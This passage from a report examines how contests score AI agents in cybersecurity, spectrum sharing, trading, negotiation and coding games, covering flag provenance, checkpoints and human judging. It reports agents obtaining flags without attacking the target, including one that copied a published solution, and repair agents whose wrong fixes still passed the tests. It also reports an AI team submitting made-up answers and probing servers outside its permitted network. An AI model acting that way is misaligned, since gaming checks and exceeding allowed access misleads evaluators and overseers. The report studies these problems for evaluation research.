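| The result comes quickly | Within seconds | Failure may take years to appear | Terms at once, consequences later |
| One contestant deserves the credit | Usually | Partly | No |
| All sides accept it as success | Yes | Usually | Not necessarily |

A leaked secret is good evidence of a successful attack only if the organisers design it carefully. The 2016 final used secret bytes that kept changing, so systems could not memorise them or find them online, as they might with flags reused from past competitions. The score also does not always show which system developed an attack. In 2016, a system that replayed a rival's attack scored the same points as the system that had developed it.

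Automated scoring can check that a repaired program still runs, that a known attack no longer works, and that ordinary requests still get the right replies, but it can't confirm that the flaw is gone. A team's clean record may also be partly due to attackers not looking in the right place.

A program can read the price in the contract and confirm that both parties signed. Whether the factory paid too much depends on the lowest price the supplier would have accepted, which the supplier has good reason to hide. The supplier might also sign without intending to deliver on time, and the factory would find out only months later. Both parties produced the agreement, so neither can take full credit for it, and they may disagree about whether it was a success. An experimenter can avoid some of these problems by telling each player beforehand what every outcome is worth, but real negotiators aren't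 given those values.

Ease of checking can also influence what a contest rewards. According to Zhang and colleagues, the organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge gave the lowest value to assessments of bug reports because validating a report is "semi-subjective".

### Proving a flaw and proving security

One working attack proves that a program has a flaw, but failed attacks cannot prove that it has none unless they cover every possible input, which is infeasible for almost any useful program. A program that reads a 20-byte message can receive 256²⁰ possible messages, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. Testing them all at a billion per second would take more than 10³¹ years.

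Testing a random sample of attacks gives only limited evidence of security. Suppose the organisers draw 3,000 attacks at random from a large collection and all of them fail. They can then be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 attacks in that collection would work, since (1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. But a real attacker searches deliberately for an input that works, possibly outside the collection, and needs to find only one.

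Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that no input will make a program violate a stated rule. Such a proof covers only that rule, and it depends on an accurate description of the program and the machine it runs on.

Price and colleagues, who designed the scoring for the Cyber Grand Challenge, write that nobody would have needed the contest if a technique existed that could list every exploitable flaw in a program. They therefore treated security as relative, and measured it by the attacks that rivals or the organisers happened to try. Under this rule, another attack can lower a defender's security score but never raise it, so a defender with a perfect score may lose it when a better attacker enters.

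Tests of whether a service still works have the same limitation. A single wrong reply proves that a repair has damaged the program, but passing thousands of tests shows only that the program still handles those particular requests. Price and colleagues describe their test suite as in effect an "automatically checkable specification" of how a program should behave. A repair that breaks behavior the suite leaves out loses no points for it.

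### Repairs that pass every test and are still wrong

After the AI Cyber Challenge, Zhang and colleagues tested two basic repair agents. Claude Code is a general-purpose coding agent, and MultiRetrieval is a simple agent specialised in repairs. An automatic check determined whether each repaired program could still be built, whether the proof of the flaw still worked, and whether the program passed its functional tests. Two reviewers then independently examined the repairs that passed.

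The reviewers rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 repairs (38%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%). These figures seem to count flaws rather than individual attempts, because the remaining 33 and 31 match the number of flaws each agent repaired correctly.

One of the wrong repairs was for Commons Compress, a Java library that unpacks archives. An archive can contain symbolic links, which are small files that point to other files. An attacker can create a link that points outside the folder where the user is unpacking the archive. A correct repair would check where each link points without changing it. The agent's repair instead turned relative links, which give a location starting from the link's own folder, into absolute ones, which give the full path. That stopped the attack and passed the tests, but if a user later moved the unpacked folder, its links would still point to the old location.

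Other repairs stopped a crash without fixing its cause. When a program got stuck in an endless loop, for example, agents often capped the number of repetitions and left the faulty logic in place. Some repairs introduced new bugs, such as a memory leak.

Both agents ran on a model from early 2025, so newer agents may well make fewer of these mistakes, but the automatic checks would still miss the ones they do make. Human review can catch them, but it is expensive. The reviewers needed two person-weeks, while language model usage for both agents cost about $341 in total.

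In the contest itself, 100% of the repairs from Shellphish's system were accurate, compared with 83.8% for Team Atlanta, 79.2% for Trail of Bits, 31.7% for Theori and 23.3% for All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain. Bursts of invalid submissions lowered the last two figures, so those figures don't reliably show how often the two systems misunderstood a flaw. Shellphish's system tested each repaired program with random inputs for five minutes before submitting it. Zhang and colleagues think this helped, but note that its perfect record may partly reflect which flaws it repaired.

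The more accurate systems generally tested repairs against several proofs, searched the repaired program for new crashes, or had a language model review the repairs. These methods catch more wrong repairs by running more checks, as the organisers' own tests do, so they have the same gap.

### How agents obtain the flag

A correct flag is easier to verify than a repair, but it proves only that the agent had the right string. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied where the flags came from by running the agent D-CIPHER with six language models on 240 tasks from four existing benchmarks. They looked for the first appearance of each of the 1,056 recovered flags in the record and checked whether the agent had attacked the target before then.

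- 72.9% of the flags followed an attack that the agent had carried out.
- 10.9% came from the agent's own reasoning, which human reviewers confirmed as a valid derivation.
- 16.2% had neither kind of support.

In one unsupported case, the agent had to download and run a program. The download failed repeatedly, so the agent declared the task "well-known" and wrote down the correct flag. In another, the agent could not reach the website it was supposed to attack, so it found the organisers' published solution on the code-sharing site GitHub and copied the flag. An ordinary benchmark would have counted both tasks as solved, even though the agent never reached either target.

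However, only 17 of the unsupported flags involved memory or an outside source, while 151 were exposed in the task's own files or environment. Contamination may still be more than a minor problem, because an agent that remembered a published method and carried it out would have been counted among the executed attacks.

Whether finding an exposed flag should count depends on what the test is for. It should count if the test measures whether a secret can be taken, since the owner has lost it either way. But a test of skill at a particular attack is of little use if many flags can be found without it. In two of the tasks, all six models recovered the flag without carrying out the intended attack. The benchmark scores for these tasks were identical, even though one simply exposed the flag and the other required a derivation, which the reviewers accepted every time.

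When Milner and colleagues counted only executed attacks, every model's score fell by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points. They report these figures as percentages, but the totals fit only if they are points. The ranking also changed, with a correlation of 0.60 between the old and new orders, where 1 would mean no change. With only six models, a few close scores could account for much of the reordering.

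Two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, read each record separately and assigned the labels. Security researchers then judged 92 runs without seeing the labels. They agreed with 93.5% of the labels that marked a genuine attack and 86.7% of those that marked a flag with no demonstrated attack. A simpler method, searching for keywords in the command that first produced the flag, did not work because it marked similar shares of both groups as suspicious: 28.2% of the flags from executed attacks and 29.0% of the unsupported ones. The same command can reflect careful analysis in one run and luck in another, so organisers have to examine the whole sequence of events.

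### Credit for getting partway

Flags also don't show how close an unsuccessful agent came to succeeding. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this with a benchmark called DeepRed. Each of its ten tasks is a vulnerable virtual computer with a published solution. They broke each solution into checkpoints, such as finding a password or gaining a first foothold on the machine, and gave agents credit for each one they reached.

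In early trials, no agent took full control of any of the ten machines, so a test that counted only complete successes would have given them all the same score. Checkpoints for partial progress separated them, with scores for ten models ranging from 5% to 35%. These were mostly cheaper or older models, so the scores don't measure what the best agents can do now.

Somebody has to decide whether an agent reached a checkpoint. Al-Kaswan and colleagues had four people mark 60 records, two people to each record, and measured how well they agreed using Cohen's kappa:

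kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the raters agreed no more often than by chance, and 1 means they always agreed. Suppose two raters each award 30% of the checkpoints. They would agree by chance 58% of the time (0.3² + 0.7²). The average kappa in the study was 0.78, which in this example would mean agreeing on about 91% of checkpoints.

In an automatic version of the scoring, one language model summarised the record and another awarded the checkpoints. The best pair reached a kappa of 0.72 with the human raters, nearly as good as the raters' agreement with each other. But when Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, kappa was negative whichever model did the judging. A poor summary can leave out the evidence that an agent succeeded.

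Checkpoint scoring also relies on the organisers knowing the right route. Al-Kaswan and colleagues say that each DeepRed task has a single solution path, and the checkpoints follow it in order. An agent that found a shorter route could take over the machine and still miss credit for finding a password it didn't need. The researchers saw no such cases when they marked records by hand. For tasks with more than one route, they recommend a separate list of checkpoints for each.

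A fixed sequence of checkpoints would be hard to write for a test of strategic competence, because the best route depends on what the opponent does, and a strong player may succeed by doing something the test's author did not foresee. Checkpoints could still record observable events, such as whether a player noticed that an opponent had changed tactics, but the organisers could not assume that every good player would reach them in the same order.

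### Exercises with human judges

Some cyber exercises include work for people to mark because a machine can't score everything. In the US Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, teams of up to eight students defend the network of a fictional business against experienced professionals, known as the red team. The student teams may not attack each other, so it is not strictly an attack-defense competition. While defending the network, students must also complete business tasks set by the organisers.

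Under NCCDC's *Rules and Requirements* (2025), the national rules for the 2026 season, teams earn points for keeping services running and completing business tasks, and lose points when the red team breaks in. In the weights published by NECCDL, which runs the competition in the northeast, services and business tasks are each worth half of the available points, and the red team can take away up to half of the total. A team that earned 40 out of 50 for services and 30 out of 50 for tasks, then lost 15 to the red team, would finish with 55. A team that kept every service running but ignored the business tasks could not get more than 50.

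For some business tasks, NECCDL's judges rank the teams against each other, so a team's points depend on how good the other teams' answers are. NECCDL doesn't tell teams what each task is worth.

Students can recover some of the points they lose to an attack by writing a report that explains what happened, what it affected and how to fix it. Under the national rules, a vague report earns nothing, and in the northeast a very poor one can increase the penalty. The reports measure whether the defenders understood the attack, which an automatic score does not.

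Human involvement doesn't remove the temptation to game the automatic scoring. For instance, a team could replace a working online shop with copies of the few pages that the scoring program requests. Under the national rules, officials can penalise or disqualify a team that makes a broken service look operational, and their rulings are final.

Anthropic has entered teams of AI agents in this competition several times. It reports that in 2025 Claude came tenth of 28 in a western qualifier, where the red team attacked Claude less aggressively than the student teams, and sixth of nine in the regional final, where Claude did not have to defend physical devices such as cameras. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that a team of up to 32 agents came seventh of 11 in the national final in April 2026. This was probably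 not an official placing, because Dakota State University's *DSU wins National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition title* (2026) mentions only ten teams and the national rules exclude exhibition teams from the ranking.

A month earlier, an AI team of 30 to 40 agents had finished fifth of nine in the western regional final, which Qweary (2026) describes from a red-team volunteer's viewpoint in *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals*. The AI team kept fewer services running than most of the student teams. Qweary believes it submitted more business-task responses than all the other teams combined, but the organisers' volunteers judged more than half of its responses nonsensical, made up or incomplete. A program that only counted submissions would have put the AI team far ahead.

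It is hard to say whether the agents had improved since 2025. They finished one place higher than the year before, but Anthropic had given the student teams an allowance to use Claude.

Qweary's account also describes a deception that an automatic score would have hidden. The AI team had printed a message boasting that it had found the red team's control server. The red team replied that the address was wrong and suggested that the agents look more closely at their own services and files. Another attacker then took down the team's router. When it came back, the agents began restoring their services but then started shutting them down again, apparently because they believed the red team had tampered with them. The services took a long time to recover.

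An availability check would have recorded the outage but not the message that seems to have caused it. The message matters more for measuring strategic competence, because the red team had guessed how its opponent would react and used that against it. This is one volunteer's interpretation, and the router failure makes the cause harder to establish, though the agents' records could help.

The same agents later probed the red team's servers. The national rules call for immediate disqualification when a team attacks anything outside its own network, but the organisers spoke to the AI team and let it keep its place in the ranking. Human officials can take circumstances into account, but their discretion makes results harder to compare between events.

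Other exercises include even more that a machine can't check. NATO's Locked Shields has legal and media tracks alongside the technical defense. In the Cyber 9/12 Strategy Challenge, students advise on how to respond to a cyber crisis. Under the 2023–24 rules (Atlantic Council, 2023), teams submit a written brief, present their advice for ten minutes and answer questions for another ten. The judges' marks for the presentation are combined with the score for the brief. Duke University's *Duke Cyber Students Advance to Semifinals* describes the 2026 scenario, in which attackers had positioned themselves inside water infrastructure. Officials from US agencies, company staff and academics sat on the panels.

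Such a panel can reward a team for anticipating how a foreign government would react, which no check on a server could do. But the judges can't see whether the team's prediction is right, because there is no opponent to react. They may also disagree more than DeepRed's raters did, because they are judging the quality of advice rather than whether an agent reached a specific milestone. Organisers could measure the disagreement by having two panels mark the same presentations independently.

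## What happened when similar contests were run outside cybersecurity?

Some organisers outside cybersecurity have run contests between opponents without human judges. They decide in advance how many points each outcome is worth to each contestant, and a program adds up the score. These assigned points replace a natural sign of success, such as a leaked secret.

DARPA used assigned payoffs for radios that had to share the airwaves. The Trading Agent Competition used them for programs that booked holidays, and a 2025 competition used them for language models that negotiated. In CodeClash, also from 2025, language models write programs that play each other at games such as poker, and the rules come from those games.

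### Radios that had to help their rivals

Two radio networks that transmit on the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other. Governments usually prevent this by licensing a band of frequencies to a single user, which wastes capacity whenever that user isn't transmitting. DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge, which ran from 2016 to 2019, tested whether radios could divide the airwaves among themselves from one second to the next. Matches took place in Colosseum, a room-sized testbed of 256 radio units connected through an emulator that imitated how signals travel in places such as a neighbourhood of Austin, Texas.

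In the final, each match had five teams with ten radios each. The organisers gave every team voice calls, videos and files to deliver. Each was worth points and came with requirements, such as a minimum speed or a maximum delay. Once a team had met the requirements for a set number of seconds in a row, it earned those points for every further second it kept meeting them.

These points were only an intermediate figure, according to Embedded Intelligence Research's *Deep Learning Collaborative Radios* (2020), the final report of the third-placed team, Zylinium. The organisers turned them into a match score for each second as follows:

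- If every team's points were above a set threshold, each team scored its own points.
- Otherwise, every team scored the points of the lowest team.

Suppose three teams share a band and the threshold is 50 points.

| Situation | Points earned by A, B and C | Match scores of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| A uses most of the band | 90, 60, 30 | 30, 30, 30 |
| A gives up some channels to C | 70, 60, 55 | 70, 60, 55 |
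| A takes too many of them back | 80, 60, 45 | 45, 45, 45 |

If A gives up channels, it loses 20 points of its own but gains 40 in the match score. Its best plan is to leave C enough channels to stay slightly above the threshold and use the rest itself. A and C therefore have a common interest until C passes the threshold, after which they compete for the same channels. This makes the match a mixed-motive game, which the Cyber Grand Challenge hardly was. In the talk *Dynamic Spectrum Sharing* (2020), Shea, a co-leader of the winning team, GatorWings, calls it a "mixed cooperative/competitive game".

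The teams also used a separate wired channel to tell each other where their radios were, which frequencies they were using or planned to use, and how well they were scoring. A team below the threshold had to report its actual score, but a team above it could report just the threshold. A leading team could therefore see who needed help but not which rivals were close behind it.

### How the radios responded to each other

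Most systems in the 2016 cyber final took little account of what their rivals were doing. Zylinium's radios, by contrast, checked the other teams' reported scores once a second and changed their behaviour accordingly. Their builders gave them these rules:

- If every team has at least 75% of the threshold, become aggressive and use more of the band.
- If the weakest team falls below 75%, step back down, one level every three seconds.
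- If Zylinium is itself the weakest, become as aggressive as possible at once.

The last rule suits the scoring, though it looks selfish. While the lowest team sets everyone's score, it helps everyone by improving its own. In its aggressive mode, Zylinium also ignored channel requests from teams above the threshold but continued to respect requests from teams below it.

In one practice match, Zylinium's network normally used 7 megahertz of a 20-megahertz band. Whenever the weakest team rose above 75% of the threshold, the network expanded to 17 megahertz, and it shrank again when that team fell back. Another team's network followed a similar pattern but took longer to release the channels.

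GatorWings' radios followed a longer set of rules, which Bowyer, Greene and colleagues describe in *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Cooperative/Competitive Dynamic Spectrum Access*. In a match with two rivals, the network gave up channels quickly if both were far below the threshold. If only one was far below, the network kept the same number of channels but avoided the ones that team was using. If both were above the threshold, it added channels, and it did so faster when a rival reported a higher score than the network's own.

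These opponents adapted in the sense that matters for strategic competence, because each network's next move depended on how its rivals were doing. However, the radios applied a rule that the engineers had worked out from the scoring formula, much as Shellphish had decided before the 2016 final to repair everything.

Some of the radios' adaptation involved no strategy. In certain scenarios, they had to avoid disturbing an existing user of the band, such as a vehicle's radar. In one run, Zylinium's system used interference reports to detect that the existing user's transmissions repeated every six seconds, and then transmitted only in the gaps. This took careful measurement, but the existing user's schedule did not depend on what the radios did.

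### Rules against learning

GatorWings also tried to teach its system when to share. Bowyer and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward, with the match score as the reward. They trained a separate learner for each rival to decide how much of that rival's part of the band to use.

Each learner described the situation with five quantities: its own score relative to the threshold, the rival's score relative to the threshold, whether the rival was the lowest scorer, how much of the band the rival was using, and how much of that GatorWings was also using. It kept an estimate, Q, of how much reward would follow from taking action A in situation S, and after each step it made a correction:

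new Q(S, A) = Q(S, A) + α × [R + γ × Q(S′, A′) − Q(S, A)]

Here R is the reward it has just received, and S′ and A′ are the next situation and action. α sets how far the estimate moves each time, and γ sets how much later rewards count. If the match went better than expected, the estimate for that action rose.

Even this simplified description allowed 10 × 10 × 2 × 20 × 20 = 80,000 situations, with 20 possible actions in each, so the learner needed 1.6 million estimates per rival. At one decision per second, a 15-minute test match would update at most 900 of those estimates. Bowyer and colleagues used a neural network to approximate the rest.

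The learned policy and the hand-written rules were compared in ten pairs of matches against the same rivals. The two did about equally well in five pairs, the rules won four, and the learned policy won one. Ten pairs are too few to settle which is better, especially since the teams' positions on the emulated map could differ within a pair, changing how much the teams interfered with each other.

Reported scores could be misleading. One pair of rivals reported high scores while actually scoring poorly. The hand-written rules treated these reports as accurate and kept adding channels. The learned policy used fewer, apparently because high reports from those two rivals had not led to good match scores in training. Neither approach earned a decent score, because the two rivals never passed the threshold in any match GatorWings played with them. The false reports could have been mistakes rather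 than bluffs. According to Shea, teams had no official score during a match and could only estimate their own.

The learned policy depended on recognising opponents. DARPA did not tell GatorWings who its rivals were, but the system could identify a team it had met before by peculiarities in the team's messages. DARPA had tried to prevent such recognition in 2016 by withholding the builders' names, but this is harder when contestants can communicate, because how they communicate can reveal who they are.

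When DARPA (2019) announced the winners, it credited GatorWings with applying reinforcement learning "to optimize each 'pocket' of available spectrum". According to Shea, however, rivals changed their strategies so quickly in the last few weeks that the trained system could not keep up, and the team switched to its hand-written rules. Shea co-led the team, so his account is probably more reliable. It also means that much of the adaptation in this contest happened between matches, when engineers watched what other teams' radios did in practice and rewrote their own.

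### A final that rewarded aggression

The final took place in Los Angeles on 23 October 2019 with ten teams. One team dropped out after each of the first five rounds, and the remaining five played a last round for prizes of $2 million, $1 million and $750,000. GatorWings beat MarmotE, a team of current and former Vanderbilt University researchers, by one point.

In the elimination rounds, a team's total was the sum of its match scores. Embedded Intelligence Research explains that points in the last round depended instead on a team's rank in each match. This change removed most of the reason to cooperate.

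Suppose a team expects to score 60 in a match while its four rivals score 80 each, and that it could jam the band so badly that everyone scores 20. In the first round, jamming gains it 20 points on each rival in the match, but it loses 40 points relative to each of the five teams not playing. In the last round, all five remaining teams play in every match, so the team loses no ground by jamming and turns last place into a five-way tie.

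Zylinium blamed its third place largely on realising too late how aggressive the other teams would be. Its radios had an aggressive setting, which the team called "Hulk Mode", and they responded to being last, but they had no other rule based on their position in the match, even though position was what mattered in the last round. According to IEEE Spectrum's *With DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge Completed, What's the Next Step*, GatorWings' system could recognise when it was playing with the strongest teams and enter a "Competition Mode", in which it hoarded channels to keep them from those teams.

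DARPA's programme manager, Paul Tilghman, said the three best teams had succeeded by "skillfully collaborating with their competitors' radios". That may well be true of the matches as a whole, because a team that made its rivals fail would have been held to the lowest score. But the teams collaborated only as far as the points rewarded it, and Shea lists as one of the contest's main lessons that the scoring rules determine how the radios share.

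The result was also very close. GatorWings had come fifth and sixth in the two preliminary events, and RCR Wireless' *DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge* reports that the team narrowly escaped elimination twice on the day. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt team wins $1M in DARPA Spectrum Challenge finale* (2019) reports that a member of the runner-up team was surprised by how few matches the last round had and how much depended on the last one.

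### Did the radios beat a fixed plan?

Besides ranking the radios, DARPA wanted to know whether any of them did better than ordinary licensing, and it tested this at the second preliminary event in December 2018. According to *Jammers, wildfires and malls* (Hill, 2018), the organisers first gave a team's radios a fixed 5 megahertz in a match with four other teams and measured everyone's performance. Then they removed the boundaries. The team passed only if it and each of the other four teams beat their own earlier results.

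Six teams passed and won $750,000 each. This pass criterion has an advantage over the final's rank-based scoring, because a team could not pass by doing less badly than its rivals. But it was generous, since each team had five attempts. If one success was enough, as Hill's account implies, a team with a 30% chance per attempt would have a 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, chance of passing.

The six winners came from a field of 15 teams. DARPA (2018) reports about 400 matches in total, each with three to five teams, and each team played in 105 of them. For the 2019 final, IEEE Spectrum reports that in some matches the five teams together transmitted 200% or 300% more data than fixed allocation would have allowed. These figures come from selected matches, and the size of the gain depends on how much of the band the fixed plan would leave idle.

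It is uncertain how much the communication between teams contributed. Stojadinovic, de Figueiredo and colleagues point out in *SC2 CIL* that nobody measured its effect in the contest, because teams could not switch off the shared language for everyone and replay a match. The team Zylinium could switch off only its own use of the other teams' messages, and it reports a huge improvement when it used them, based on one comparison.

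Stojadinovic and colleagues built a much simpler test, in which each pair of radios chose one of 32 channels at random in every one-second slot. The pairs either shared no information or announced their choices, in which case a pair with N others on its channel transmitted with probability 1/(N + 1). Announcing choices raised total throughput by about 5% with eight pairs and by over 12% with 40.

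These appear to be percentage points of the highest possible throughput, so the benefit in a crowded band is larger than it looks. With 40 pairs and no announcements, the chance that none of the other 39 picks the same channel is (31/32)³⁹, or about 29%. Adding 12 points improves that by about two fifths. However, this test gave the radios no incentive to mislead each other, and they always followed the back-off rule, whereas the contestants were trying to win.

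All of these results come from testbeds. Colosseum used real radios, but their signals passed through an emulator, and every user of the band was either a contestant or part of the scenario. DARPA did not claim that the technology was ready for the market, and IEEE Spectrum noted that the systems might be less altruistic than real use requires. RCR Wireless reported plans to try the contestants' decision software on standard 5G radios at a testbed in Salt Lake City. *DoD to invest $2.7 million in spectrum-sharing research*, also from RCR Wireless, describes a Defense Department project there with Zylinium that was to show two mobile operators sharing a band. Such tests could show whether a good contest radio is useful to an operator, but they would not show whether the winning team had the best radio unless several finalists took part.

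### Travel agents with made-up clients

The Trading Agent Competition, which began in 2000, had to score how well holidays suited travellers, which is a matter of taste. Spectrum sharing mostly avoids this problem because organisers can check whether a video was delivered. The Trading Agent Competition solved it by using simulated clients. Each contestant was a program acting as a travel agent for eight of them, all wanting to travel within the same five-day period. *ATTac-2000* (2011) explains that the organisers' system gave each client random preferences for travel dates, hotel and entertainment.

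They expressed these preferences as numbers. *Decision-Theoretic Bidding Based on Learned Density Models in Simultaneous, Interacting Auctions* (2011), a description of the 2001 entrant ATTac-2001, gives the value of a complete trip:

client's utility = 1,000 − travel penalty + hotel bonus + fun bonus

According to *Price Prediction in a Trading Agent Competition* (2011), an agent's score was the total for its eight clients minus what it had spent. A penalty lowered a client's total if the travel dates differed from those the client wanted. Two bonuses could raise it: a hotel bonus, equal to what that client would pay for the better of two hotels, and a fun bonus, equal to the value of any entertainment tickets.

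Suppose a simulated client travels on slightly wrong dates, for a penalty of 100, stays in the better hotel, which is worth 80 to this client, and sees a show worth 150. The trip is worth 1,000 − 100 + 80 + 150 = 1,130. If the agent paid 700 for it, the client adds 430 to the score. The organisers' computer could calculate this immediately.

Eight agents played in each game, each with eight clients, so there were 64 clients. In the version *RoxyBot-06* (2014) describes, a game lasted nine minutes. Each agent knew what its own clients wanted but not what the other 56 wanted. This preserves an important difficulty of real bargaining, in which the other side's limits are hidden. The organisers can still score the result exactly because they know what every client wants.

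How much an agent's result depended on its rivals differed from one market to another:

- Flight prices followed a random process, so an agent had to decide when to buy but did not have to consider the other agents.
- Hotel rooms were scarce. Each of the two hotels had 16 rooms per night, or 32 between them, for up to 64 clients. The 16 highest bids won the rooms, so the price depended on how badly other agents wanted them.
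- Agents received some entertainment tickets at random and could trade them with each other. An agent whose clients disliked theatre could sell its tickets to one whose clients loved it, and both would gain.

The ticket market therefore had mixed motives, like the radio contest, while the hotel auctions were closer to a straight competition. The agents adapted during the game, because they saw hotel prices change every minute and could revise their bids. In the first year, the hotel auctions usually all closed at the end, so an agent could wait until the last moment to show how much it wanted a room. Later rules closed one randomly chosen hotel auction each minute, so an agent that waited could miss the room it needed.

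However, responding to prices is a limited kind of strategic behaviour. The designers of ATTac-2001 used learned statistical models to decide on bids, and *RoxyBot-06* likewise combines prediction with optimisation. An agent can do this well without modelling its seven rivals individually. For example, it can predict that hotel rooms will be expensive on the second night without knowing which rival wants them or why. A high score could also reflect logistical skill in fitting flights, rooms and tickets into eight trips.

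Luck also played a part, since some agents received clients who were easier to please or more useful tickets. The organisers reduced its influence by having agents play many games. In 2001, each agent played about 270 in the qualifying round, and those that reached the seeding round played about 315 there. This was practical because each game lasted only minutes. DARPA scored each of its cyber finals, which took hours or days, once.

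The invented clients made the contest less realistic. *Decision-Theoretic Bidding Based on Learned Density Models in Simultaneous, Interacting Auctions* calls it unrealistic to assume that an agent would have complete and reliable access to its clients' utility functions, "or even that the client would". A human travel agent has to ask customers what they want, and a customer may say that the dates are fixed and then change them on hearing the price, or may not know how much a better hotel is worth until seeing a photograph of the worse one. The contest left out this part of the job to make the rest measurable. The paper says it is not hard to imagine agents bidding for such complicated packages in the future, but an agent's tournament score would not show how well it could find out what a customer wanted.

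### More than one way to win a negotiation

Negotiation combines hidden values with free conversation. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025) describes the International AI Negotiations Competition, in which people wrote and repeatedly refined instructions for negotiating agents based on large language models. The organisers then ran about 120,000 negotiations between the agents, in several scenarios with different characteristics and objectives.

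Adaptation could therefore happen during a negotiation, when an agent responded to what its counterpart wrote, or between versions, when a person revised the instructions. A good result might be due to either, as in DARPA's radio contest, where engineers rewrote their radios' rules in the weeks before the final.

The harder problem is deciding who did well. Take the sale of a used car that is worth at least $8,000 to the seller and at most $10,000 to the buyer. Any price in between benefits both, and there is $2,000 to divide. Imagine two agents that each play the seller 100 times:

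| | Tough agent | Friendly agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deals reached | 40 | 90 |
| Average gain per deal | $1,600 | $1,000 |
| Average gain per negotiation | $640 | $900 |
| Average gain for the buyer per negotiation | $160 | $900 |

The tough agent ranks first if the organisers count the gain per completed deal. If they count failed negotiations as zero, the friendly agent ranks first, and its lead is much larger if they also count the buyer's gain. Assigned payoffs make every figure in the table exact, but the organisers still have to choose which row determines the winner. A seller with one car and a queue of buyers loses little when a deal fails, so the tough agent may be the better choice. A dealer who depends on returning customers would prefer the friendly one.

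Contests in which agents negotiate over several issues can measure more skills than those with only one. When the parties bargain over both price and delivery date, they can increase the total value of the deal if each concedes on the issue it cares less about. An agent may be good at increasing that total but poor at securing a share of it, or the reverse. A single score, like the one used in the Trading Agent Competition, does not show these differences.

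Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that the classical theory of negotiation between people remains relevant to AI agents, but that negotiation between AI agents also has its own dynamics, which require new theory. If some tactics work only against language models, an agent could rank highly in the competition by using them and still do badly against a human buyer. The large number of negotiations, roughly 120,000, doesn't rule this out, because all of them were between AI agents. Testing whether the rankings apply to negotiations with people would require the highest- and lowest-ranked agents to negotiate with people for real stakes.

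### Programs that change between rounds

*CodeClash* (2025) pits language models against each other in programming tournaments. In each round, every model edits its own program, and the programs then compete in an arena such as BattleSnake (snakes try to survive on a grid), RoboCode (tanks fight), or no-limit Texas hold'em poker. The models then receive the results and edit their programs again.

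The models cannot intervene while their programs are playing, so they adapt only between rounds. A program can still adapt within a match if the model wrote it to do so, for example by counting how often a poker opponent bluffs. Builders in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge also had to program every response beforehand, but in CodeClash the builder is a language model and can revise its program after each round. The CodeClash models work on private copies of their code, whereas rivals in the Cyber Grand Challenge could download every replacement.

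The success criterion is clear without invented payoffs, because the rules of the game determine which snake survived. The models must work out for themselves how to improve, including whether to write tests, study the record of the last match or start again from scratch. CodeClash therefore requires more of them than a benchmark that specifies what each piece of code should do.

Eight models played 1,680 tournaments in six arenas, or ten per pair in each arena if every pair met equally often. A model's solutions became less alike over the rounds, even against the same opponent in the same arena. *CodeClash* takes this as a sign of creativity, but also reports that all the models had trouble interpreting match results, checking that their changes worked and keeping their code organized.

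Both findings matter for whether the models learned from defeat, because a model can rewrite its program after every loss without making it better suited to the opponent. Suppose a snake keeps dying because it traps itself in corners. A model that reads the record correctly will change how the snake plans its path, but one that misreads it might make the snake faster at finding food, and the snake would reach the corner sooner.

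An organiser could distinguish the two by playing the old and new versions against the same unchanged opponent. The organiser could also give some models the record of an unrelated match. If those models improved as much as the others, they would be learning about the game in general rather than about this opponent. Jain and colleagues ran a similar test in Security Arena. They removed the attackers' memory, and the attackers stopped winning.

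The eight models date from 2025, and newer ones may interpret their defeats better. Researchers have also begun to train models for this task. *Coaching Qwen3 Coder 30B to Think Like a CodeClash Arena Agent* (2026) rewrites a stronger model's tournament records as sequences of observation, thought and action. A smaller model trained on these is supposed to learn to look at the record and reason about why it won or lost before making edits. If such training works, a higher CodeClash ranking will be harder to interpret, because a model may have learned how to compete in these arenas without getting better at understanding opponents elsewhere.

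### Who chooses the goal?

The four contests differ in how directly the contestants could respond to each other, and in where the measure of success came from.

| Contest | Opponents | When contestants could adapt | Source of the success criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum Collaboration Challenge | Up to four other radio networks | Every second, and between matches through their engineers | Points and a threshold set by DARPA |
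| Trading Agent Competition | Seven other trading programs | During each game, as prices changed | Clients' preferences, drawn at random |
| AI negotiation competition | Agents instructed by other participants | During each conversation, and when people revised the instructions | Objectives written into each scenario |
| CodeClash | Programs written by other models | Between rounds | The rules of each game |

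The radio contest comes closest to a test of strategic competence because its contestants had to help and compete with the same rivals, they adapted during play, and DARPA compared the outcome with an outside standard. A change in the payoffs also had its most visible effect in this contest. When the last round began to reward rank, hoarding channels became more attractive, although DARPA was still looking for radios that share well.

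A network that kept sharing generously because it was built to use the airwaves efficiently would have served DARPA's purpose and lost. Unlike the radios, the engineers could notice that the scoring had diverged from that purpose, and GatorWings evidently planned for it. But the contest gave the engineers no reason to do anything except pursue points.

When a contest's designer assigns a value to every outcome, contestants can show how well they pursue a goal, but not whether they can judge which goal is worth pursuing. An invented traveller's 80-point preference for the better hotel, for example, matters only because the organisers decided that it does. Cyber contests assign points too, but those points represent something that a server's owner would care about anyway.

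An assigned goal is no obstacle to measuring strategic competence, which does not include choosing goals. It is a problem when a contest score is supposed to show that an agent could be trusted to negotiate on its own. A factory may tell its buyer to get the lowest possible price for parts. A good buyer who learns that this price would bankrupt the supplier asks whether the factory really wants that. In a contest scored on low prices, an agent that bankrupts the supplier beats one that uses a turn to ask.

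## How far can a contest ranking be trusted as a measure of ability?

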